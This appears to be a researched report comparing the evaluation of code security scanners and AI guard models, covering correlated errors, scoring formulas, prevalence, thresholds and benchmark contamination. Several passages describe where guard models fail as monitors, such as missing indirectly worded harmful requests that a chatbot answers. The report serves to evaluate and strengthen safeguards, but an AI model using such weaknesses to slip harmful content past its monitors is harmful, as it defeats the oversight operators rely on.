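Two guard models trained on the same public data can have the same gaps. If a dataset contains few threats in Bengali, for example, both may recognise them poorly. Two guard models built on the same base model may also share its weaknesses, such as a poor grasp of slang, even if their makers trained them on different examples.

Most of the evidence for this comes from general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same errors if they share a developer or base architecture. Accurate models also had more errors in common than inaccurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If guard models follow this pattern, two excellent products may complement each other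 less than their makers' separate scores suggest.

Reading models' activations instead of their text does not ensure that their errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for activation probes and 0.25 for written verdicts. The probes agreed on fewer false claims, but only because they were more accurate.

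Karne's experiments identify one shared weakness more precisely, showing that monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. One test used indirect requests that Gemma answered. Karne left their text unchanged but shifted the activations of the guard model Qwen3Guard towards those for blunt wording, and the share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Training Qwen3Guard on all three wordings, along with harmless examples, raised its recall from 24% to 89% on requests that Gemma answers. Correcting a known weakness in one guard model can evidently help much more than adding a second model with the same weakness.

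Some harmful requests may be hard for any safeguard to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that most of the association between safeguards disappeared once they accounted for how easily the unprotected chatbot produced each kind of harmful answer. This result excludes the guard model, which blocked almost everything. To isolate the effect of shared training, researchers could build four guard models from two base models and two datasets, then compare which harmful items each pair misses. None of these studies did this.

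### Rankings and the choice of a second tool

CAS concluded from its 2010 study that scanners are not interchangeable and that complementary ones can achieve better results together. A buyer cannot tell from a ranking of single tools which ones are complementary. On XSS, for example, RIPS and WeVerca together found 73% of the flaws, while RIPS and Pixy together found 68%, with slightly more false alarms. A buyer who already had RIPS might still choose Pixy from a ranking, because Pixy alone found 24% and WeVerca alone found 20%.

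Published results for individual items would also let buyers compare pairs of guard models. The 14 models that Harsh and colleagues tested form 91 pairs, and a computer could compare each pair with the best single model at the same false positive rate. Karne's best pair looked much less useful when compared this way. Part of the top pair's lead will be luck because it is picked from 91, so a buyer should test that pair on new messages before paying for a second guardrail.

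## From counts to scores and rankings

A ranking needs one number per tool, and several formulas can produce one from the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Two evaluators with the same verdicts can rank different tools first because they chose different formulas. Each formula implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more flaw or harmful message. For guardrails, a sensible trade-off also depends on how rare harmful messages are, so the leader on a public test can be a poor choice for a live service.

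### Three winners in one scanner test

In the Java part of the fifth SATE, three scanners each came first on a different measure, according to NIST's 2018 report.

| Measure | What it counts | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable recall | Flaws found, out of those the tool is meant to detect | Tool M | 78% |
| Coverage | Types of flaw the tool can detect, out of all types in the test | Tool L | 56% |
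| Discrimination rate | Matched pairs in which the tool flags the bad version and not the good one | Tool N | 93% |

Suppose a test has ten examples of each of 100 types of flaw. A tool that detects only SQL injection, and finds nine of those ten examples, has an applicable recall of 90% but finds 0.9% of all the flaws. A tool that finds one example of every type has full coverage but a recall of 10%.

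Tool N's 93% must be a share of the matched pairs whose flaw it found, not of all matched pairs. If it were a share of all pairs, Tool N would have found at least 93% of the flaws, but even the leader on applicable recall found only 78% of the flaws it was meant to detect. A discrimination rate calculated this way ignores misses, so a tool could reach 100% by finding a single flaw and not flagging its sound counterpart.

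Applicable recall also depends on someone deciding what a tool is meant to detect. For the fifth SATE, NIST asked each team for a Coverage Claims Representation, a list of the weaknesses its tool can find. If a team submits the list before the test, it cannot later drop the types its tool missed. It can still leave out types it expects to do badly on, which raises applicable recall but lowers the coverage it can claim, so evaluators should publish both figures.

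Coverage complicates guard model scores too. ShieldGemma's recall of 45% in the test by Harsh and colleagues could simply mean that the test contained many harms outside its four policies. But its policies cover both hate speech and harassment, and it flagged 65% of the hate speech but only 16.5% of the harassment. Its definition of harassment may be narrower than the one behind the labels, so coverage may explain part of this gap as well.

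MetaHateBERT, a small classifier built to detect hate speech, had the lowest recall of the 14 models, at 16%. Harsh and colleagues conclude that specialised models fail to generalise to other categories. That is true, but MetaHateBERT also did badly in its own category, finding only 20% of the hate speech.

### Two guardrails with the same score

OWASP's *Benchmark* gives each scanner a score equal to its recall minus its false positive rate, multiplied by 100. A tool with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 93. The formula, known as Youden's index, comes from medical testing. Its advantage is that a tool scores 0 if it flags everything, flags nothing or flags code at random. A tool that flags sound code at a higher rate than flawed code has a negative score.

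On matched pairs, the score equals the share of pairs in which the tool flags only the bad version minus the share in which it flags only the good one. Pairs in which it flags both versions raise recall and the false positive rate equally, so they cancel out.

However, two tools with the same score can behave very differently. The table compares two invented guardrails on a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

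| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 5% |
| Recall minus false positive rate | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 300 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 299,700 | 49,950 |

Guardrail A catches 250 more harmful requests than B but also blocks 249,750 more harmless ones, or 999 for each additional harmful request caught. A is the better choice only if missing a harmful request is more than 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. An operator might accept that rate to stop requests for instructions to build a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to accept it to stop requests for insults.

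In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, one miss lowers the OWASP score as much as (1 − π)/π false alarms. That ratio is 1 when half of the test items are harmful. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, it is 999, a weighting that few readers of the score will have in mind.

F1 breaks the tie between A and B, but the test set determines which of them wins. F1 can be written as

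`F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)`

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. If half of the test items are harmful, A has an F1 of 0.84 and B has 0.80. If a tenth are harmful, B wins by 0.65 to 0.41, because there are now nine harmless items for each harmful one and A wrongly flags many of them. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so a guardrail gets no direct credit for the harmless messages it lets through.

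### Prevalence in the test and in real traffic

Evaluators put many harmful items in a test because they need enough of them to measure recall. Real traffic may contain very few. The table shows a guardrail with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% at four levels of prevalence.

| Share of items that are harmful | Precision | F1 | OWASP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 | 85 |
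| 10% | 66.7% | 0.77 | 85 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.26 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 85 |

The guardrail makes decisions the same way in every row. In a million requests with 1,000 harmful ones, it catches 900 of the harmful requests and blocks 49,950 harmless ones. An operator who had seen only the 94.7% would expect about one block in 19 to be a mistake, but about 55 out of 56 are.

The guardrail would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its blocks to be correct at this prevalence. Anthropic's combined system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so such low rates seem possible, at least for a narrow set of harms. But with a false positive rate of 0.09%, a test with 700 harmless items would produce less than one false alarm on average, so it could not show whether a guardrail had achieved that rate.

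The table assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the traffic changes, but they may not. Most harmless messages to a pharmacy's chatbot are easier to recognise as harmless than XSTest's question about killing weeds, so the false positive rate could be well below the test's. Recall could be lower than in the test if real attackers disguise their requests better than the people who wrote the test prompts. An operator can correct precision for prevalence with simple arithmetic, but needs new measurements to detect these other changes.

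### Winners among 14 guard models

Harsh and colleagues presented their results at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They lead with Qwen Guard's recall of 83.97% and the finding that some widely used models missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. (MetaHateBERT missed even more, 84%.)

Of the 79,331 items in the test set, 35,938 (45%) are harmless. That is plenty for measuring false alarms, but all of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores. About 79% of them score between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the 0.5 cut-off for unsafe items. The other three sources supplied only harmful items, so every model has 100% precision on them, no matter how many harmless requests of the same kind it would have blocked.

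Based on the published figures, Qwen Guard flagged an estimated 25% of the 7,479 items with a toxicity score of 0.3 or less, and Nemotron Safety flagged an estimated 9%. These items are the clearer cases, so Qwen Guard's false alarms are not limited to borderline items.

The next table shows five of the models and a worthless tool that flags everything. The false positive rates and OWASP-style scores are calculated from the published results. Because of rounding, a score can differ by one point from the difference between the true and false positive rates.

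| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | OWASP-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84% | 46% | 69% | 0.756 | 38 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 75% | 0.761 | 46 |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 77% | 0.726 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 82% | 0.586 | 34 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 81% | 0.380 | 18 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 55% | 0.707 | 0 |

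Qwen Guard has the highest recall, ShieldGemma the highest precision, GPT-OSS Safeguard the lowest false positive rate, and Nemotron Safety the highest F1 and OWASP-style score. Qwen Guard ranks only seventh of the 14 models on the OWASP-style score. A tool that flags everything has a higher F1 than eight of the 14 models, because more than half of the items are unsafe. This is a good reason to include such a tool's result with any table of F1 scores.

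The model with the highest F1 also changes with the toxicity cut-off used to label the test set. Harsh and colleagues recalculated their results at other cut-offs, which changes the labels but not the models' verdicts. Qwen Guard has the highest F1 at cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.4, Nemotron Safety at 0.5, DynaGuard at 0.6 and Granite Guardian at 0.7. Over this range, the unsafe share of the test set falls from 91% to 24%, so models that flag a lot lose their advantage. The researchers describe the rankings as stable, which is true of Qwen Guard's first place in recall but not of the F1 ranking.

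### Opposite errors in Safety-Flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested ten models in 2026. A test on harmful items alone would have missed the main weakness of one of them. The benchmark has about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, and roughly half of the items are harmful. Hu asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each item. Hu also ran four guard models on six of the datasets, leaving out the seventh because it contains moral judgements, which guard models are not built to make. The table shows some of the results.

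| Model | Type | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | OWASP-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General-purpose | 84.8% | 7.7% | 7.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | General-purpose | 9.8% | 54.1% | 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General-purpose | 27.2% | 7.5% | 65.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard model | 3.8% | 50.2% | 46.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 4.8% | 34.5% | 60.7 |
| Aegis | Guard model | 18.7% | 16.7% | 64.6 |
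| WildGuard | Guard model | 13.1% | 10.9% | 76.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B, which is a general-purpose model rather than a guard model, flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it had been to come out to one's parents. Of the five such models that Hu ranked, Llama came second on recall, almost level with Gemma-2-9B, but last on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items.

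OLMo-2-7B made the opposite error when it let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Of the same five models, it had the fewest false alarms and, on average, the most accurate stated probabilities, so it would have ranked first on two more measures.

Llama Guard 3 and Aegis are a real example of the problem with Guardrails A and B. Their OWASP-style scores are fairly close, at 61 and 65. If their error rates stayed the same on a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, Llama Guard 3 would miss 345 harmful requests and block about 48,000 harmless ones, while Aegis would miss 167 and block about 187,000. Aegis and WildGuard had a small advantage in the test because each had trained on data that overlapped with one of the test datasets.

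### What an error costs

A guardrail blocks messages automatically, so its errors are harder to undo than a scanner's. If it wrongly blocks a harmless question, the customer gets no answer, and if it misses a harmful one, the user has an answer within seconds. A developer can dismiss a scanner's false alarm after a few minutes, and if the scanner misses a flaw, a code review or a later test may still find it before an attacker does.

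Precision is therefore a better measure for scanners than for guardrails. Developers see only the warnings, and if nine out of ten are wrong, they will probably stop reading them. A chatbot's customers care what share of their harmless questions the guardrail blocks, which is the false positive rate. On the million requests above, nearly 99% of Guardrail B's blocks are mistakes, yet 95% of harmless requests get through. An operator who employs people to review the blocks would need both numbers.

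Hu combines the two kinds of error in a formula for the average cost per message:

`cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate`

π is again the prevalence, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When λ is 1 and prevalence is 5% or less, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of the six general-purpose models, although it misses more than half of the harmful content.

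The comparison that favors OLMo-2-7B leaves out the option of having no filter. At a prevalence of 1% and a λ of 1, OLMo-2-7B has an expected loss of 0.102 per message, while a filter that flags nothing has an expected loss of 0.01. OLMo-2-7B is worth running at that prevalence only if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. For Guardrail B, at one harmful request in 1,000, that threshold is 71 times. Rankings by expected loss should include a filter that flags nothing, since some products may not beat it.

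A single λ is also too simple, because some harms are much worse than others. The test by Harsh and colleagues contains 173 items about suicide and self-harm, which make up 0.4% of its unsafe items. A guard model that missed all of them would lose less than half a percentage point of recall, but a counselling service would be right to reject it.

Operators can reduce the difference from scanners by sending uncertain cases to a person. The six general-purpose models in Hu's test had an average error rate of 26%, which fell to 15% on the half of the items each model was most confident about. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 14% to 4%, but OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32% to 25%. A busy chatbot's operator could not have people read half of its messages while customers wait, but a social platform might review a small share of posts this way.

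### One model at several thresholds

Guardrails A and B could be the same product set to different thresholds. If an operator raised A's threshold, it might flag fewer messages, both harmful and harmless, and have exactly B's error rates. When each product is tested at only one threshold, a difference in error rates could therefore reflect how well the products distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, how readily they flag messages, or both.

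The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard suggest how much this can matter. It ranked 13th of 14 by recall in the test by Harsh and colleagues, but it was the best single monitor in Karne's test, which set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless messages. The two tests used different prompts, so thresholds may not explain all of the difference. But in the first test gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7% of the harmless items and Qwen Guard flagged 46%, and recall at such different rates is weak evidence about which model detects harm better.

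The same objection applies to a broader claim by Harsh and colleagues, that larger guard models are not safer. They found almost no correlation between size and recall. The largest model, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed three quarters of the unsafe items, but it also had the lowest false positive rate of the 14 models. Harsh and colleagues themselves suspect that the makers of larger models put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Testing whether size helps would require comparing recall at equal false positive rates.

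Even the layout of a question can change a model's error rates. Hu's prompt offered two answers, (A) to flag an item and (B) not to. Swapping the letters cut the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B flagged from 97% to 33%, while its misses rose only from 0% to 3%. On the moral judgements, the swap raised the share of harmless items that OLMo-2-7B flagged from 3% to 73% and cut the share of harmful ones it missed from 80% to 2%. Guard models trained on one fixed format may be less sensitive to this, but an evaluator who writes a new prompt for a general-purpose model is also choosing its operating point, perhaps without noticing.

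Setting a threshold deliberately is hard when most of a guard model's scores are close to 0 or 1, because moving the threshold then changes few verdicts. A guard model built on a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To get a score, an evaluator takes the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" and rescales them so that they add up to 1. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.30 and "safe" has 0.10, the score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, did this for nine guard models on 12 datasets. On one widely used set of prompts, three of the four models whose scores they plotted gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would change few of these models' verdicts.

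A score can also mean different things on different data. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 4% on one dataset to 34% on another. A threshold that works on one kind of traffic may therefore fail on another. In Hu's test, a standard correction called temperature scaling made the general-purpose models' probabilities much more accurate. This makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it can't give the operator a better combination of recall and false alarms because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

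Scanners have operating points too. OWASP counts a warning about a weakness that nobody can exploit as a false positive. But if a scanner marks such warnings separately, OWASP's scoring program can filter them out before calculating the score, which then applies to the scanner with that filter on.

An evaluator can avoid relying on one threshold by publishing the whole curve of recall against false positive rate. AUROC summarises that curve in one number, but it also reflects thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that blocks 40% of harmless messages. Each ROC-AUC figure from Harsh and colleagues matches the average of a model's recall and specificity at a single setting, so it is the OWASP score on a different scale, not a summary of a curve. An operator who can tolerate blocking 1% of harmless messages should look for recall at a 1% false positive rate, which Karne reports, preferably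 measured on messages like the operator's own.

### Why NIST does not rank scanners

NIST has repeatedly warned against using SATE results to choose tools, with good reason. In 2008 it could not vouch for its own verdicts. Later results were more reliable, but Delaitre and colleagues found in the sixth SATE that they varied widely between programs and types of flaw, so a ranking on one program may not hold on the next.

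NIST also depends on toolmakers who take part voluntarily. For the fifth SATE, NIST stopped releasing the tools' output and its detailed analysis of their warnings, to encourage wider participation. A public ranking would presumably have kept more toolmakers away. Under this policy, however, buyers can read that Tool M had the highest applicable recall but can't find out who sells it.

NIST is right to reject a single overall ranking, but some tools can be compared without weighing misses against false alarms. If one tool has a higher recall and a lower false positive rate than another, it did better on that test, however bad each kind of error is. In Harsh and colleagues' results, six of the 14 guard models do worse than some other model on both measures. For example, Nemotron Safety has a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 31%, compared with 74% and 33% for WildGuard. An operator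 with similar traffic who cannot change the thresholds could drop those six, provided the differences are too large to be due to chance. The other eight include Qwen Guard, Nemotron Safety and gpt-oss-safeguard, and which of them is best depends on how bad a miss and a needless block would each be for the operator.

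## Tools tuned to public tests

Anyone who can download a test and its answers can raise a tool's score without making the tool better at anything else. OWASP publishes a spreadsheet with the correct answer for every case in its Benchmark, and most guardrail datasets are also public, with their labels. The best commercial static scanner scored 33 on the OWASP Benchmark in 2015, and by 2024 one vendor had announced a score of 100. Some of that rise came from better scanners, but some came from tuning, from using a different kind of tool, and from removing inconvenient cases. The most striking evidence of tuning in guardrails is a large fall in accuracy on new prompts, though much of that fall may have other causes.

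### Rules, settings and training data

Large test suites often reuse a few building blocks, so one new rule can correct hundreds of answers. ShiftLeft, a company that sold a static scanner, traced all 290 of its false alarms on the OWASP Benchmark to three reused code snippets. In one, a program puts a visitor's text and a harmless text into the same collection, then takes out only the harmless one. The scanner treated the whole collection as dangerous. Special handling for the three snippets would have raised ShiftLeft's score from 75 to 100. The company says it could have added this handling, but that doing so would have been "intellectually dishonest" because it needed too much extra computation for the real product.

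Vendors can also choose settings to suit a test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran five guard models with seven prompt templates each. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the template, and was 63% with its own. A vendor who tried all seven and published the best result would gain six percentage points without changing the model. OWASP asks anyone who publishes a score to disclose the configuration and any changes to the default rules, which at least makes this kind of tuning visible.

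Guard models are also open to accidental contamination, because their makers gather training data from public sources that may contain test items or close copies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) checked for this after training its guard model and found overlap with four of its benchmarks. The overlap affected 27% of a Russian test of prompt injection but only 3% of ToxicChat. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a safety training corpus overlapped with 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but with only two of AdvBench's 520.

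### OWASP Benchmark scores, 2015 to 2024

Contrast Security, which sells a competing kind of tool, publicised the score of 33 for the best commercial static scanner. The table compares that score with later ones.

| Tool | Type | Cases counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six anonymous commercial scanners | SAST | All of version 1.1 | 17 to 33 |
| FindSecBugs 1.4.0 | SAST | All | 12 |
| FindSecBugs 1.4.6 | SAST | All | 39 |
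| ShiftLeft | SAST | All 2,740 of version 1.2 | 75 |
| SonarQube Developer Edition, 2019 | SAST | 1,200 selected cases | 84 |
| Datadog Code Security, 2024 | IAST | All | 100 |

Secodis, a security consultancy, considers it clear that the developers of FindSecBugs, a free scanner, tuned it to the Benchmark. That may well be true, but the scanner's score of 39 is its recall of 97% minus its false positive rate of 58%. A tool closely fitted to the Benchmark's answers would not flag more than half of the test cases that have no vulnerability.

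Vicente and Engel (2024), in *Datadog Code Security achieves 100 percent accuracy in OWASP Benchmark*, credit the perfect score to IAST, which is a different kind of tool from a static scanner. OWASP supplies a script that triggers every test case, so an IAST tool can observe every flaw as the code runs. ShiftLeft points out that this removes the main difficulty of testing a running program, which is reaching all of its code. The rise from 33 to 100 is therefore a poor measure of progress in static scanning. ShiftLeft's score of 75 is a better measure, although it also comes from a vendor that had studied the test.

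### What SonarSource learned from the suite

SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* gives the best insider account of tuning. The company, which makes SonarQube, began building a new security engine in 2018 and measured it on the Benchmark's 1,572 injection cases. At first the engine found 27% of the flaws and flagged 21% of the decoys, for a score of 6.

The developers learned from the mistakes what the engine lacked. They made it track values in arrays and collections, follow data through the fields of objects, and recognise more of the standard methods that make text safe. Recall rose to 74%. Real Java programs also keep data in collections and objects, so these changes should help on almost any code. Secodis, despite its complaint about tuning, also says the suite helps toolmakers improve their products.

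The engine still flagged 30% of the decoys, but SonarSource disagreed with some of the benchmark's answers. In many decoys, the vulnerable code sits in a branch that can never run. OWASP counts a warning about it as a false alarm, while SonarSource expects such branches to be used eventually and wants the flaw fixed. SonarSource also rejected most of the path traversal cases, which count creating a file object as a flaw even if the program never reads or writes the file. It discarded 372 of the 1,572 cases and scored 84 on the rest.

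The score of 84 can't be compared with other tools' scores, because SonarSource chose the cases after seeing its own errors. Its reasons are respectable, but a vendor with worse reasons could raise its score the same way. In 2023 a user reported 46 for a later version on the full suite. That figure is also questionable, since the user had to repair the scoring script and the scanner apparently flagged every SQL injection decoy.

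Sometimes a scanner would have to get worse to score higher. *Java SAST Benchmarks*, a later SonarSource article by Tristant, describes a test case that stores a visitor's text in a session variable called `userid`. The benchmark counts this as a flaw. A simple rule would catch it, but the same rule would flag a program that stores the visitor's preferred language in a variable called `lang`, which is common and normally harmless. SonarSource leaves out about 7% of the suite because whether those cases are flaws depends on what the program is for.

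A developer can tell whether tuning is useful by checking each change on code from outside the test suite. SonarSource began collecting real vulnerabilities for this purpose, taking the code as it was just before open-source developers fixed it.

### High scores and modern web code

Konstantinov and Iarlykanova wrote 33 realistic vulnerabilities in Python, using the web framework Flask. Their *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, contrasted detection rates of 80% to 100% on the OWASP Benchmark with 0% on these examples. In one example, a shop checks a customer's discount codes and removes duplicates from the checked list, but then applies the codes from the original list. Each function looks reasonable on its own, but a customer who enters a single-use code twice gets the discount twice.

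The contrast is weak evidence of tuning because the examples differ from the Benchmark in both language and type of flaw. Most scanners trace dangerous text to a dangerous operation, and the discount flaw involves neither, so a scanner that was never tuned to the Benchmark would probably miss it too. To detect tuning, a researcher would need new Java injection flaws that are about as hard to find as OWASP's but built from different snippets.

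Konstantinov and Iarlykanova make a more convincing argument about incentives. They say no benchmark contains flaws like the ones in their paper, so customers don't expect scanners to find such flaws and vendors have no reason to try. If they are right, it would be worth tuning scanners to a test that included these flaws.

### A guard model that fell from 91% to 34%

Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points. Young suggests that training data may have included the public prompts, though he accepts that this is unproven. He concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, rather than on overall accuracy.

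Accuracy on the two sets of prompts is hard to compare because their shares of harmless prompts differ greatly. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A filter that let everything through would therefore have an accuracy of 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, and would seem to generalise badly even though it had learned nothing. The paper states a total of 1,445 prompts, but the rows in its table of sources add up to 1,545. The extra 100 are probably harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that went unscored, since the published accuracies fit a test with 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts.

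Recall on the harmful prompts is a fairer comparison. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Young's figures, and the ranges allow for any result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
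| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy dropped by 26 points, but its recall hardly changed, so the mix of prompts explains most of the drop. Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than 50 points, so the mix explains little of its result.

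Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's stability is weak evidence that it works well, because random guessing would show no gap in recall between the two sets. Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard flagged only 9% of the harmless prompts overall.

### Contamination and its rivals

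Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but only if it were extensive. If the model's true recall on unfamiliar prompts were about 33%, it would need to have memorised about 85% of the public harmful prompts to reach 90%. This is possible, since the public datasets are small and easy to download, but Young did not examine the training data.

The new prompts may simply be harder. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as needing more understanding of context. A guard model trained on neither set would probably do worse on the new one. Models from several companies did badly on the same new prompts. In one category of 28 prompts, the best model caught only a quarter.

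Some of the new prompts also seem to be labelled under a policy that the guard models were never trained to enforce. In one of Young's examples, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died, and in another, someone asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Both come from categories in which nearly every prompt is labelled harmful. A guard model trained to detect violence, weapons and hate speech would let both through, and most operators would want it to. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the labelling, but this measures only agreement between the annotators.

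A mismatch of this kind can produce very low scores by itself. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a detector from ProtectAI caught none of the harmful requests, but it was built to detect prompt injection, so the result is not evidence for or against memorisation.

An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers would write one set of new prompts that match the public ones in topic and openness, and another set of new prompts that are harder. Each set would have the same number of harmless prompts, and every label would follow a policy that developers say their guard models enforce.

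| Comparison | What changes | What a fall in recall would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompts and matched new ones | Familiarity | Contamination or tuning |
| Matched new prompts and harder new ones | Difficulty | Harder prompts |
| The same prompts under a familiar and an unfamiliar policy | Policy | Trouble with unfamiliar rules |

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) already makes a comparison similar to the last one for guardrails that screen images. It tests them on policies used in training and on held-out policies, and checks whether a model's verdict on an image changes when the policy does.

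Developers who control the training data can check more directly whether overlap with the test explains a model's scores, by removing everything that resembles the test, training the model again and comparing the results. *StepGuard* (2026) made this comparison for an AI agent guardrail and found no systematic decline after filtering, so overlap probably wasn't the main reason for the guardrail's good results.

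The filter has to catch reworded copies, which is difficult. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items equivalent to questions in two programming benchmarks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent items they had found. Better filters are possible. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers compared meaning as well as wording and removed 20,671 training samples that matched 6% of their benchmark questions.

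In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. Reworded copies raised accuracy as much as exact ones. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this comparison is less informative because the model scored near chance there. If guard models behave similarly, holding back half of a dataset will not reveal contamination, because training on one half improves the score on the other. The matched new prompts would have to come from different writers.

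### One dataset for training and testing

The same danger arises when a developer openly splits one dataset into training and test parts. The score can be too high even if no test item appears in the training data, because both parts share the same sources, style and annotators' habits.

*When Benchmarks Lie* measured the effect with classifiers that read a language model's activations. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.997 on new items from the datasets used to train it. When the researcher left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, AUROC fell to 0.912. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other items from it and 69.1% when it did not, although the two figures come from different samples. Another classifier correctly identified which dataset an item came from 96.6% of the time, so the datasets evidently have recognisable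 styles. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) combined 13 datasets into one collection for both training and testing. They trained a guard model, GGuard, on it and compared it with other moderators on a test set of nearly 6,700 items and on five outside datasets. The table gives macro-F1 for the test set and the average macro-F1 across the outside datasets.

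| Moderator | GuardEval test set | Five outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GGuard | 0.832 | 0.782 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.614 | 0.66 |

GGuard's lead over OpenAI's service shrinks from 0.19 on its own test to 0.08 elsewhere. It came first on only two of the five outside datasets, and Llama Guard 3 beat it on XSTest by 0.904 to 0.864. GGuard still looks like a good model, but a buyer should use the outside results. Even those may slightly overstate its performance, because one of its training sources gathers more than 60 earlier hate speech datasets and the paper describes no check for duplicates.

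Machlovi and colleagues also report that WildGuard scored 0.889 on its own test set and 0.278 on GuardEval's, which they take as a sign that it generalises poorly. But 0.278 is lower than the macro-F1 of 0.33 that a model would get on a balanced test by giving every item the same label. WildGuard also scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on prompts or answers from three other datasets in the collection, so a fault in the prompt format or label conversion seems at least as likely a cause as tuning.

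### Private and rotating test sets

An evaluator can prevent most tuning by keeping the test private. Replacing the test regularly also helps, especially for guardrails. Unlike scanners, guardrails face people who change their inputs in response, so a fixed test set becomes outdated faster.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* compared models on messages about new threats that none of them had seen. It also used public benchmarks to check that updates had not damaged the guardrail's general performance. The developers then released the new test sets, so others can now check the labels but can also train on the items. The next comparison will therefore need new items.

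A private test can still be easy. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write a private test of 50 items for their small detector, partly because public benchmarks might be contaminated. One version of the detector had an F1 of 0.87 on the private test and 0.67 on a public set of 200 prompts. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced well-known attacks. A test is also hard to keep private when an evaluator has to send the prompts to a vendor's servers.

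The main drawback of keeping test cases secret is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in them. Toolmakers and researchers found wrong or doubtful answers in Juliet, the OWASP Benchmark and EVMbench because they could read the test cases. Young understandably withheld the full prompts to prevent misuse, but this means readers cannot count the doubtful labels. If 40 of the 135 "harmful" prompts were harmless under Qwen3Guard's policy and it let all 40 through, its recall on the other 95 would be between 41% and 52%, instead of the 29% to 36% in the table.

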